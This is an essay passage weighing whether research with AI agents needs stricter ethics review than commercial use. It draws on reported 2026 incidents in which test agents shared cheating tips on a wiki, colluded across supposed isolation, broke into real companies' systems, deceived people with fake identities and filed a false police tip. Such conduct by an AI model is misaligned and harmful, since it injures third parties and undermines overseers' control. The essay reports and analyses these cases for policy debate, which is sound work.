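The first of OpenAI's two incidents involved DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language wiki about programming. Agents working on the company's evaluation tasks used it as a message board and shared tips for cheating. According to Nolan, the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Nolan adds that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

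In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking part in a cybersecurity test for which OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The evaluation nonprofit METR sent staff to OpenAI to study the records, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

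OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The most serious case exposed a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a malicious software package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

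Those tests were supposed to be offline, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that the model used fake identities to deceive people. AISI published its account on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

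The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a much more mundane exercise. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the police use to collect information about unsolved killings (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. The tip ended up in spam, but the police called the delay in telling them about it unacceptable.

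| Incident | Scale | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on DseWiki | More than 15,000 edits | Over about two months; moderators were deleting pages by June | Early September |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | About 700 agents | From 11 July | 21 July, 10 days later |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Six runs, three organisations | From April | 30 July, at least three months after the earliest |
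| Anthropic's fourth incident | One run | January | 9 September, about eight months later |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | One form | 18 July | 9 October, 83 days later |

The delay was by far the shortest in the one case where the victim had the skill and tools to catch the intruder. In the other cases, outsiders mostly learned what had happened when the company told them or a journalist found out. The model submitted the form in July, but Anthropic didn't inform the Philadelphia police until 7 October, about two weeks after it discovered the problem.

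None of these incidents came from a university study, so they are evidence about unreviewed research that a rule aimed at universities would not cover. Defenders of the present system who cite them also have to argue for reviewing company tests, and many critics would agree.

### Are research agents riskier at equal access?

Some tests are probably riskier than ordinary use. The clearest reason is that the people running them may turn off protections. Anthropic says it runs its cybersecurity evaluations without the usual filters to measure what the model can do by itself. AISI's tests also ran without the cyber safeguards. When Anthropic later replayed its first three incidents, it found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and that the filters that screen autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two.

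Some tests also use models that nobody outside the company has tried. The models in Anthropic's four incidents included an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. These tests are meant to examine unfamiliar models, but the testers therefore know less about what might happen than a company does when it sells a model after months of use.

The tasks can add to the risk. In the cybersecurity exercises, the models had to break into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of data, and the instructions didn't restrict where they could look. Each of the seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Few customers ask an agent to attack a target for a day unsupervised. The Philadelphia case is different, because Haiku 4.5 is a modest model and filling in a web form is an everyday task. But the instruction to invent tasks for random pages was unusual. A customer with an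 ordinary errand would not have sent an agent to a murder inquiry without any information to report.

The number of agents also matters. When a customer's agent gets stuck, usually no other agents are involved. OpenAI's test ran many agents on similar tasks at once. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. By working together, they accomplished things that no single agent could have.

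How far this carries over to products depends on why the models misbehaved. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. If so, a customer's agent would rarely be in the same position. The company had changed its view by September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets might be real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue and was reckless in pursuing its task.

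A reckless model is a problem in a product as well as in a test. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for break-ins, but a model running an errand could be reckless in milder ways. In a simulated exercise resembling the real ones, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic has doubts about how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

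There is also evidence that agents go wrong in ordinary use, not only in tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers actions observed both in tests and while the company's own staff were using Claude. Employees who use an agent to get work done are much closer to customers than to scientists. The actions included submitting a sensitive form on a real website and accessing data that the site had restricted. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. The investigation led the company to suspend live internet access in its internal evaluations.

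Some customers of commercial agents want to do harm, while research teams may be careless but rarely intend harm. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that over the previous six months it had disrupted a series of cyber operations that used Claude. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups and financially motivated criminals.

This suggests that the label "research" is a poor guide to risk. A university team that pays for a released model usually gets the same safeguards as any other customer, and if it gives the agent a narrow task and watches it closely, its study may well be safer than ordinary use. The same reasoning doesn't cover a company testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off. A rule could name the conditions that made the 2026 tests dangerous, which are fairly easy to list, instead of asking whether the work is research.

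### Why incident counts can't settle the question

It is tempting to compare the number of incidents in tests with the number in products. The tests would look much worse, since they account for most of the cases described above. But the number of incidents that the public hears about depends on how many times people run agents, how often a run causes harm, and how often somebody notices the harm and discloses it:

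known incidents = runs × harm per run × share of harms detected and disclosed

Risk is the number of incidents per run, but the number the public learns of also depends on how many runs there are and what share of incidents the company finds and discloses. Suppose a company makes 1 million test runs, its customers start 1 billion sessions, and the public learns of 10 incidents from each. If the company finds and discloses every incident, tests are 1,000 times as risky per run. If it finds and discloses every test incident but only one in 1,000 customer incidents, there were 10,000 customer incidents and the two risks are equal.

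The rate of break-ins Anthropic reports depends heavily on which runs it counts. Its first review found that Claude broke into real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Its later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and confirmed seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell almost 3,000-fold between July and September because the second search included an enormous number of transcripts where the model had little chance to affect anyone. Only 9.2 million of them, about 2%, needed a closer look after a first scan for signs of internet access. AISI's figure of 9 in 43 differs from both because every run had internet access and AISI counted a wider range of unwanted actions.

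The September search covered many transcripts, but the categories that Anthropic lists are security tests, other evaluations, training runs and the logs of agents working under other agents. They don't include customers' sessions. The search therefore shows that severe break-ins were rare in a large body of mostly internal records, but it can't show whether they were more or less common among customers, which is the comparison this debate needs.

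Detection is probably uneven too. Companies keep full records of their tests and can search them later, as Anthropic did. A customer's agent may run on several companies' systems, and the stranger who receives its message may never learn that an agent wrote it. Disclosure is also partly voluntary, since no American law required OpenAI to publish what its agents had done to the wiki. A company that searches carefully and reports what it finds will look more dangerous than one that does neither. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two reports in nine days didn't establish a pattern across the industry. The later disclosures add little evidence of one, because they concern models from the same two companies.

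A fair test would give the same agent the same access in both settings, monitor both equally closely, and count harms to third parties per session. It would also have to count trivial and serious harms separately, because adding a thousand unwanted emails to one break-in would produce a misleading total.

Even a reliable answer would leave room for disagreement. Suppose research runs were 100 times as risky as ordinary product runs, but product runs were 10,000 times as common. Products would then cause about 99% of the harm. A defender of review could reasonably say that each study still deserves a closer look than each product run, while a critic could again object that reviewing research is futile when most of the harm comes from products.

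## Does the purpose of research justify stricter rules?

There is no good evidence that research agents are riskier than commercial agents with the same access, so a defender of research-only review needs a reason that doesn't depend on the amount of risk. The usual reason is that research uses some people's time mostly to benefit others. Suppose a shopper sends an agent to haggle over a second-hand bicycle. The shopper chose the agent, gets the bicycle, and loses money if the agent buys the wrong one. If a researcher sends the same agent to see how it haggles, the seller spends time on a study whose findings mostly benefit other people. The defender concludes that someone independent should check whether the knowledge is worth the risk, because the researcher is a poor judge of that.

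But the seller's position is much the same in both cases, and most of the difficulties with this reply come from that.

### The Belmont line between research and practice

The distinction between research and practice comes from medicine. In 1974 the US Congress created a National Commission to protect people who take part in biomedical and behavioural research, and told it to consider where research ends and accepted medical practice begins. The Commission's answer, in HHS's *The Belmont Report* (April 1979), is that practice mostly means interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client" that have a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis and permits conclusions, and so contributes to generalizable knowledge, a phrase the Common Rule still uses.

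Whether an activity counts as research depends on its aim. A surgeon who tries a radically new technique on one patient isn't necessarily doing research, although the Commission wanted such techniques to be formally studied early. An activity that includes any element of research requires review, even if it is also practice.

A study in which agents email strangers so that researchers can count how often the agents lie is clearly research. A customer's agent that asks a hotel about parking is not doing research, but it isn't a good example of practice either, because the client is the customer, not the hotel clerk who has to answer. The Commission mostly had in mind a doctor and a patient, where the person at risk is also the person the doctor is trying to help. It knew of exceptions, such as blood donation, and classed them as practice anyway.

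A company's A/B test can count as research under this distinction, and the Commission's general rule would then call for review. Such tests mostly avoid review because of who funds them, not their purpose.

The Commission also declined to make policy on social experimentation, deliberately leaving it for others to decide, because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical research. Releasing an agent among strangers to see what happens looks more like a social experiment than a drug trial. Anyone who cites Belmont in favour of reviewing such a study is therefore extending it to work it did not set policy for.

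The history gives another reason for caution. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) draws on transcripts of the Commission's meetings and finds that the Commission never concluded research is riskier than practice. Stephen Toulmin, a staff member, suspected that Congress had assumed it was. The commissioners thought medical practice needed better oversight too, but they had no authority over it, and one of them, Robert Cooke, said a bill covering practice would never have passed. The commissioners also invented the term "generalizable knowledge" and barely debated what it meant.

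The line may be in the right place even if politics influenced where it was drawn. But the Commission drew it to tell committees which projects to review, and left open whether everything on the other side could safely go without review.

### Wilson and Hunter's case for treating research differently

In *Research Exceptionalism* (2010), the philosophers James Wilson and David Hunter try to justify stricter rules for research on people. They start by conceding much of what critics say. Research faces far stricter rules than many other activities that seem at least as risky, and they argue that the usual reasons don't justify the difference.

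A reason for stricter rules on research has to separate research from other activities with the same risk, so the reason can't be risk. Driving is dangerous enough to need fairly strict rules but, as Wilson and Hunter observe, it doesn't need ethics committees. Television producers didn't ask a committee before re-enacting Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. Wilson and Hunter think no committee would be likely to approve the original experiments now. Mollen later argues in much the same way against four supposed differences between reviewed and unreviewed research.

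*In defence of governance* (Sheehan, Dunn and Sahan, 2018) found similar problems in looking for a general justification for overseeing social research. Public funding can't justify overseeing all of it, because private donors and charities pay for some. Preventing harm can't either, because some studies carry hardly any risk. The paper defends oversight on the ground that asking questions about the world is part of a flourishing human life, and that society should care whether its members flourish. This might explain why society has a stake in how researchers work. But someone who gets an unwanted email from an agent has the same complaint whether or not the email was sent for research, and the argument does little to address that complaint.

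Wilson and Hunter are left with three reasons for treating research as a special case. We can test how well these reasons apply to agents with a hypothetical university study in which an agent emails 300 strangers to ask for donations to a charity.

One reason is that research typically puts people at risk who don't benefit from it. The 300 strangers lose some time and may believe something false, while the findings help people who build or use agents. This is true even if the researchers record only what the agent does. *Who is the research subject in cluster randomized trials in health research?* proposes that a research subject is anyone whose interests may suffer from a study's interventions, a definition that includes the strangers.

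If the charity runs the agent itself, the strangers lose just as much, and the charity gets the money. Wilson and Hunter's point distinguishes research from medical treatment but not from a fundraising campaign, because neither a study nor a campaign is run for the recipient's benefit.

Research also depends on public trust. If people learned that universities were letting agents email them false claims, some might stop answering genuine surveys or volunteering for trials. Other researchers would bear most of that loss, so universities have a reason to monitor one another's studies. A hobbyist who sent the same emails wouldn't damage trust in science, at least not directly.

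The risk to public trust is a real difference between research and hobby use, but a rule based on it protects research more than it protects the strangers. If a study upset people and nobody traced it to a university, trust in universities would not suffer, but the strangers would be no better off. Mollen's doubts about public trust as a justification apply here too.

Wilson and Hunter's remaining reason is that research raises moral questions complex enough to need a committee. They think professional codes of ethics are too blunt for difficult cases, and that a group with varied views and experience is likely to judge better than one person. Among other arguments, they cite Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If five people each independently have a 60% chance of finding the one right answer to a question, a majority of them will be right about 68% of the time. If each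 has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, so a committee that doesn't understand agents could do worse than any one of its members alone.

A competent committee would ask whether the agent will invent facts about the charity, whether a person should read each of the 300 emails before the agent sends it, and whether 30 recipients would be enough. These concerns are realistic, given what AI Village's agents told charities. But a company deciding whether its sales agent may write to strangers faces the same questions. If research needs a committee because these questions are complex, the company needs one too.

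### Risks that other people impose

Critics can take the point about benefit further, because people often impose risks on others in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* gives driving, smoking and flushing waste down the drain as examples, and adds that philosophers have written surprisingly little about when such risks are acceptable.

A defender of stricter rules can answer that most of these risks are part of a fair exchange, whereas a study's subjects get no comparable benefit. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from having roads. A shop has to deal with some tiresome enquiries, but it also gets customers.

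This works fairly well for shops, but not for Rob Pike, who got nothing from an agent's thank-you email, or for Scott Shambaugh, who got nothing from a hobbyist's attempt to have bugs fixed. And if a benefit as general as having roads counts, research can qualify too, because anyone with an email address gains if researchers work out how to stop agents from pestering people.

Research might also warrant stricter rules because science has a particular history of sacrificing individuals for the general good. *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* quotes the 1975 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement on medical research, which held that the interests of science and society should never take precedence over the subject's well-being. Under that principle, a researcher can't justify harming someone merely by pointing to the value of the results. But it would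 be strange to let a company justify the same harm by its revenue.

### Companies learn from their customers

Companies can learn a great deal from how their agents behave among real people, and may use what they learn to improve the next version. This is another problem for the benefit argument, which depends on the assumption that research produces knowledge and commerce does not.

Defenders of stricter rules for research have a good argument when a company's learning is only a by-product of serving customers. If a customer wants an agent to book a table, the restaurant gets the call whether or not the company later studies the record. Studying it adds little risk for the restaurant beyond the risk to its staff's privacy. In a study, the restaurant gets the call only because somebody wants to learn from it, so it makes sense to ask whether the learning justifies the call.

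Wilson and Hunter mention the distinction between research and audit. A hospital that checks its infection rate against a fixed standard is doing an audit, which presumably isn't research because the result describes only that hospital. A company might similarly check whether its agent books the wrong date in fewer than 1% of calls. But if the company has the agent call restaurants that no customer asked about, to find out which tone of voice gets the best response, it is bothering those restaurants to gain knowledge, just as a university study would. Several of the break-ins of 2026 also happened in tests that companies ran to learn about their models.

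To be consistent, a defender of stricter rules based on the purpose of research should hold that these tests need review too. *Ethical review should apply to non-academic research, too*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, argues that academic research may be considerably less dangerous than the research nobody regulates, and that if some research is worth monitoring, all of it is. This position keeps the purpose of research as the trigger for review, but it can't justify reviewing only universities.

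### Why burden the more valuable activity?

The benefit argument also oddly supports a rule that would make a study wait for approval but let a less beneficial errand with the same expected harm go ahead. Suppose that each exposes strangers to an expected harm *H*, and that the study has an expected benefit *S* and the errand a smaller expected benefit *E*. If an activity is acceptable whenever its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and the errand passes because *E* > *H*, then the study passes too, because *S* > *E* > *H*. Sven Ove Hansson, in the abstract reproduced on PhilArchive, finds the case for stricter rules on research weak and sees a stronger case for more lenient rules for research than for other activities.

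A defender of stricter rules for research should question the assumption that a study is worth more than a commercial agent's errand. Plenty of studies teach nobody anything, while a customer who pays for an agent presumably thinks the errand is worth something. A committee can check whether a study is designed well enough to answer its question, which matters because the value of the answer is supposed to justify bothering people. On this view, review helps to identify valuable research rather than penalising it.

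Believing that their work is valuable can also make people careless about others. Martyn Hammersley, writing in Times Higher Education in 2023, recalls that colleagues criticised some early medical researchers for putting their careers and the likely value of their findings ahead of their patients' interests. A researcher who expects to make millions of agents safer might easily decide that it is acceptable for one agent to annoy a few hundred people.

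This check takes time, and critics of mandatory review often complain that it delays valuable studies. *How not to argue against mandatory ethics review* (2012) calls this and other common complaints weak at best as reasons for going back to simply trusting researchers. That seems right as a reply to someone who wants to abolish review, but it doesn't explain why companies should get the trust that researchers don't. People in AI companies can also be ambitious and believe in the importance of their work, and a company has a financial reason to overestimate the value of its product.

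Defenders of stricter rules for research can still argue that a customer's willingness to pay is some evidence that an errand is worthwhile, and that studies lack this evidence. But the customer doesn't pay for any harm to strangers, so their willingness to pay shows only that the errand is worthwhile to them, as sending spam is to spammers.

### Employers and volunteer organisers

Research rules also seem oddly strict compared with the rules for work. *The exceptional ethics of the investigator-subject relationship* (2010), published in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, examines six rules that committees enforce. Investigators must design scientifically valid studies, minimise risks, and let subjects withdraw unconditionally. They must not pay subjects to take risks, or pay them too much, and they must secure access to effective treatment for them after a trial. The article argues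 that employers and volunteer organisers seem to have the same kind of relationship with their workers and volunteers, yet nobody would consider holding them to these rules. It concludes that the six rules need re-examining.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer made a similar complaint the same year. He asked why paying people to take risks should be suspect in research when society pays coal miners, firefighters and pizza deliverers to do so. He also asked why research subjects should be free to leave at almost any time when people in other parts of life make binding commitments in exchange for benefits.

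Defenders reply that the relationships differ. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials* reviewed the debate over trials that test treatments in ordinary medical care. Six of the seven articles that discussed the line between research and practice rejected it, pointing out that practice is sometimes riskier. The review answers that the line is based on the relationship, not the level of risk. Doctors owe their patients loyalty and personal care, and a researcher's relationship with a participant is different.

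That may be a good reply in a hospital, but it is weak when applied to agents. Someone who gets an email from a researcher's agent usually has no relationship with the researcher, or with the hobbyist or company whose agent emails them the next day. Most of the six rules also don't fit this person, because nobody offers to pay them and they can't withdraw from an email they have already read.

The rules on valid design and minimising risk do carry over. A committee could stop a badly designed study that would bother 300 people and teach nobody anything, or ask for changes to it. But the rule on minimising risk applies equally to companies, which also shouldn't bother people more than their purpose requires. Only the requirement for scientific validity is specific to research. It exists because the knowledge gained is what might justify bothering people.

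### The same agent rings 200 shops

Over St Patrick's weekend in March 2026, an AI voice agent called Rachel rang more than 3,000 Irish pubs to ask the price of a pint of Guinness. Matt Cortland, the founder of an AI startup, built the agent and used Claude to turn the answers into a price index (Fortune, 2026). According to Laois Nationalist's *AI chatbot discovers Laois is cheapest on average for pint of Guinness*, Rachel asked the price, said thanks and hung up. About 2,000 pubs answered and more than 1,000 gave a price. Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* (2026) adds that only a handful seemed to realise the caller was an AI, and that Ireland's statistics office had stopped tracking pint prices 14 years earlier.

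An agent could ring 200 shops to ask the price of a particular kettle, either for a shopper who wants to buy it at the lowest price or for researchers who want to know how shop staff react to an AI caller. The agent uses the same words in both cases, and each call takes two minutes.

Much is the same for the shops whether the calls are for research or a commercial service, and the person who answers can't tell which it is. Together, the shops spend 400 minutes on the phone. Each call may keep a customer waiting, and the agent may mishear a price or ask a confusing question.

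Unlike the researchers, the shopper will buy a kettle from one of the shops. Suppose the sale earns that shop a profit of €20 and two minutes of an employee's time costs 50 cents. If the shopper's agent rings 200 shops, each equally likely to make the sale, each can expect to gain 10 cents from it. The average shop therefore loses 40 cents on the shopper's call and 50 cents on the researchers'. If the agent rang only five shops, each could expect to gain €4, well above the cost of the call. The break-even point is 40 shops. A person would probably give up well before 40, but an agent can easily ring 200.

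Price enquiries are a fair exchange only if the shopper doesn't make too many. A shopper who makes 200 calls puts a small burden on nearly every shop for their own benefit, and the study is only slightly worse for the shops.

The study may differ more in how it affects the staff. The researchers keep a record of how each person reacted, and someone who lost their temper could be recognisable in it. They may also want to vary the calls, perhaps by having the agent interrupt people or ask the same question three times, which a shopper has no reason to do. This can make a study much worse for staff than an errand, but a study that used polite calls and stored no names would avoid these problems. Collecting prices can also raise the privacy problem. The Guinndex's *AI engineer uses voice agent to call every pub in Ireland* (2026), the press release for Cortland's index, carries a note that the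 quotations were edited in August to remove identifiable staff.

A defender of research-only review would say that shops have phones so that shoppers can ask about prices, while the researchers are using the staff for a purpose of their own. A committee could ask whether 50 calls would be enough, and forbid the rude versions. It could also ask why the researchers chose shop staff. The Belmont Commission warned against picking subjects simply because they are easily available, and shop staff are easy to reach because answering the phone is part of their job.

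A critic would answer that somebody should ask the shopper about the number of calls too. The study might even help the shops, if it led companies to make agents that hang up sooner. Review is also expensive for such small harms. Wilson and Hunter cite a 2008 estimate that a British committee spent £800 considering an application and the researcher spent £850 preparing it. For 200 calls, that comes to £8.25 a call, many times the value of the two minutes. That seems excessive for polite questions about a kettle, but much more reasonable if the agent is going to provoke people and record what they say.

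### Research as such, or risk for other people's benefit?

The defenders' strongest point is Wilson and Hunter's, about people who bear a risk without benefiting from it. If an agent is going to act on people for someone else's purposes, someone other than the operator should have considered those people's interests, because the operator has other things in mind. But this applies to the shop staff in both versions of the kettle example, and to Shambaugh as much as to Pike. It supports some check on risks imposed on people for others' benefit, whether or not those risks come from research.

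Wilson and Hunter leave open whether all research deserves special treatment or only certain kinds, such as clinical trials. They suggest one way to defend the broader claim. Problematic studies may be hard to tell from harmless ones without looking closely, in which case it could be better to send every study to a committee. That argument is weaker for agents because some of the most important facts are easy to establish in advance, such as whether an agent will work in a sealed copy of a website or email real people, and whether a person will read the messages before they are sent.

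A more practical reason to start with research is that a study usually has a written plan and a team that can wait a few weeks for an answer. A shopper may decide on the way home to have an agent ring some shops, and no committee could review the request in time. Prior review therefore suits studies better than errands, even if the errands are just as bad for the people who answer the phone.

But companies have plans and teams too. When a company decides that its shopping agent may ring up to 200 shops without asking, that one decision applies to every customer, and a committee could examine it beforehand as easily as a study. The legal scholar Carl Coleman has proposed basing ethics review on something other than whether an activity is research. If the reason for review is that strangers bear risks for somebody else's benefit, a committee has more reason to review the company's decision,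 which allows 200 calls per customer, than a single study that makes 200 calls in all.

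## Does the lack of consent set research apart?

The second reply to the consistency objection is that research can involve people who haven't consented to it. Someone who signs up for a shopping agent has agreed to use it and accepted some risk, while a stranger who gets an email from a researcher's agent never agreed to take part in a study. Defenders of research-only review say that if researchers don't ask the stranger for consent, they should at least ask a committee for approval.

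This compares the customer of a product with the stranger in a study. But products reach strangers too, and studies often have willing participants.

### Who agreed to what?

Suppose a customer tells a company's agent to phone a restaurant and book a table. The company runs the agent, so it is the operator. The customer gives the agent its task, so they are the user. The waiter who answers is the person contacted. A diner who can't pay the bill because the waiter is on the phone is a bystander, someone the agent affects but doesn't contact. The waiter and the diner are both third parties. A hobbyist is usually both the operator and the user of their agent.

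| Who consents? | Reviewed research | Unreviewed research | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User | Usually, by agreeing to join the study | To the product's terms, but often not to the test | To the product's terms |
| Person contacted | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |
| Bystander | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

The user's consent is often weaker in a company's test than in a university study. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, companies don't ask users of social media platforms to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests. A university team studying the same users would normally have to ask for their consent or persuade a committee to waive it.

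Third parties are in much the same position whether a researcher, a company or a hobbyist runs the agent. A customer can accept the risk that an agent will waste their own money, but can't accept a risk on behalf of a third party such as a waiter. So the lack of consent sets research apart only if third parties have a complaint against researchers that they don't have against companies and hobbyists.

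### Does a published phone number invite researchers?

Research may differ from commercial use because people who publish their contact details invite only some uses. A shop owner who puts a phone number online for customers hasn't agreed to take part in experiments, even if the experimenter asks exactly what a customer would ask.

The idea fits a common account of consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a person consents to an act "under a certain description". A patient who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination hasn't agreed to the same touch for another reason. Likewise, a shop assistant who is willing to tell a shopper the price of a kettle hasn't necessarily agreed to tell a researcher who wants to see how she reacts to an AI caller. She may also have been misled, since she probably thinks the call could lead to a sale.

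Many commercial agents weren't invited either. A bakery that publishes an email address for orders hasn't asked for automated sales messages from a software company. Neither the iLands agent that offered a memo nor the agent that emailed Schneier was invited. The invitation argument separates customers from everyone else, which puts the researcher in the same group as the salesperson, who doesn't need a committee's approval.

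A defender could answer that businesses expect sales messages, often send them themselves, and have in effect accepted them as part of having a public address. This is a reasonable point about an occasional message from a human. But businesses also expect the occasional survey, and expecting a message is different from agreeing to it, since most people with an email address expect spam without having agreed to receive it.

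Some research is also acceptable under this argument. For example, a researcher's agent might order printer paper at full price, which is the kind of business the stationer published its address to attract. If the researcher records only whether the agent chose the right paper, the stationer seems to have no grounds for complaint. Some ordinary use, however, goes beyond the invitation, such as having an agent ring 200 shops about the same kettle.

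A good way to judge an agent's message is still to ask why the recipient published their address. That test would have counted against the false claims AI Village agents sent to charities, and against a company that sent similar ones.

### Is being studied a separate wrong?

Defenders can instead argue that studying people without their consent wrongs them in a way that contacting them doesn't. International law gives this some support. *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research* quotes the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which nobody may be "subjected without his free consent to medical or scientific experimentation". But that sentence belongs to an article that also bans torture, and its drafters were not considering contact by email. *Surrogate consent* also says the right isn't absolute.

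A study can wrong people without injuring them. In 1963, for example, researchers injected patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York with live cancer cells, without telling them what the injections contained or that they weren't for the patients' benefit. The researchers argued that they didn't need to tell anyone because there was no serious risk, but they still violated the patients' right to decide what happened to their bodies. That right isn't at stake in a phone call, and the case doesn't establish a general right not to be studied.

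Evidence from less invasive research is more relevant. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* (2025) cites studies in which many people wanted to know whether they were in research even when researchers didn't need their consent. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* argues that consent matters even when researchers only read existing records, partly because people's values affect which research they want to support. A shop assistant who thinks she will lose her job to AI callers might gladly answer a shopper's question but resent spending the same two minutes helping to improve the callers. Reddit users had a similar complaint when they learned that University of Zurich researchers had secretly tested AI-written comments on them.

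Studying people without their consent distinguishes research from ordinary use, because a customer who uses an agent to buy a kettle isn't studying anybody. But a company that tests its agent's manner on shop staff is studying them just as a university would be, and they are even less likely to find out. If being studied without consent wrongs them, they have the same complaint against the company as against the university.

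It also doesn't apply to much of the research that the proposed rule would cover. When researchers record only whether an agent told the truth, they aren't really studying the recipients. The recipients may still dislike having been contacted, but that is a different complaint from having been studied without consent.

A researcher can also easily address most of the concern about being studied by telling people afterwards that they were part of a study, explaining its purpose, and deleting their answers if they object. A committee might have to insist on these steps.

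### Wertheimer on why research needs consent

Research ethics usually bases the requirement for consent on respect for persons. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* describes this standard view, in which people who can make responsible choices have a moral worth that others must respect by honouring those choices. If the requirement followed directly from autonomy in this way, enlisting a stranger in research without asking would be wrong however small the burden.

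In "(Why) should we require consent to participation in research?", Alan Wertheimer asked whether a government could legitimately force people to take part in research. Governments already make people pay taxes and serve on juries for benefits that others share, and jury service can take far more time than a blood test for a study. Anyone who accepts these demands can't reject compulsory research simply because it overrides autonomy. Wertheimer concluded that no simple principle, such as autonomy, bodily integrity or the rule against using people merely as a means, explains the consent requirement.

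Wertheimer still thought that research should require consent. He distinguished first-order reasons, which concern whether a particular act is wrong, from second-order reasons, which concern what general rule to adopt. He argued that forcing someone into a particular study might be justifiable, but that there are good reasons for a general rule against it. *The First- and Second-Order Ethical Reasons Approach* (Battisti, Capulli and Picozzi, 2024) applies the same distinction to trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its second-order reasons include protecting the weaker party and maintaining trust in science.

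In *The most plausible pro-coercion view*, Barnhill (2015) replied to Wertheimer by describing a milder form of compulsion. Researchers would still need a person's informed agreement, but the government could penalise people who refused. Nobody in the dispute about agents proposes anything like this. The exchange is relevant because it separates whether a study wrongs a person who didn't consent from whether a rule requiring consent is a good one, and the second reply conflates these questions.

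Wertheimer's approach lets defenders of research-only review argue that a stricter rule for researchers works better overall, without having to show that a researcher's email is worse for the recipient than a company's identical email. A speed limit can similarly be a good rule even though some drivers could safely exceed it.

But the second-order reasons apply to companies too. A stranger is the weaker party when dealing with either a university or a large AI company. Trust in science is specific to research, but protecting it doesn't necessarily protect the stranger. Defenders of reviewing only research would need evidence that a rule for researchers prevents more harm than a similar rule for companies, or is less burdensome.

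Wertheimer later wrote *When and Why Is Research without Consent Permissible?* (2016) with Luke Gelinas and Franklin Miller. The paper gives two grounds for research without consent, both of which require that getting consent is impracticable. The first is that the study infringes no right of the participants, and the second is that the infringement is minor and the expected social value of the research outweighs it. A polite email to a published address probably qualifies on the first ground. An email containing invented claims might infringe a right not to be deceived, in which case the study would have to be valuable enough to outweigh the infringement.

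### When a committee can waive consent

The Common Rule allows similar exceptions. A committee may waive consent if it finds that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
2. the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
3. if the research uses identifiable private information or biological samples, it could not practicably use them in a form that doesn't identify people;
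4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare; and
5. the researchers will give the subjects more information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

These conditions matter only if the people an agent contacts count as human subjects, which is debatable. Suppose they do, and take the earlier example of a university's agent that emails 300 strangers to ask for charitable donations.

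The risk depends on how much freedom the agent has. A committee can read a fixed email in advance, but an agent writes its own emails and may invent facts or keep writing to someone who has said no. The risk is probably minimal if a team member approves each message, but probably more than minimal if the agent can also publish posts about people who turn it down.

The rule defines minimal risk by comparison with the risks people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The more unwanted messages people get from commercial agents, then, the easier it is to argue that one more from a university adds no unusual risk. Critics may welcome that, but oddly, it means bad behaviour by companies would loosen the standard for researchers. Committees can avoid this by asking which risks people reasonably accept in daily life, instead of just which ones they face.

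The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. If the researchers want to know how people react to an unexpected request from an agent, warning the recipients would spoil the study. If they only want to know whether the agent lies, they could recruit 300 volunteers who agree to receive its emails. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* quotes the Belmont Report's advice to distinguish studies that disclosure would invalidate from those where it would "simply inconvenience the investigator".

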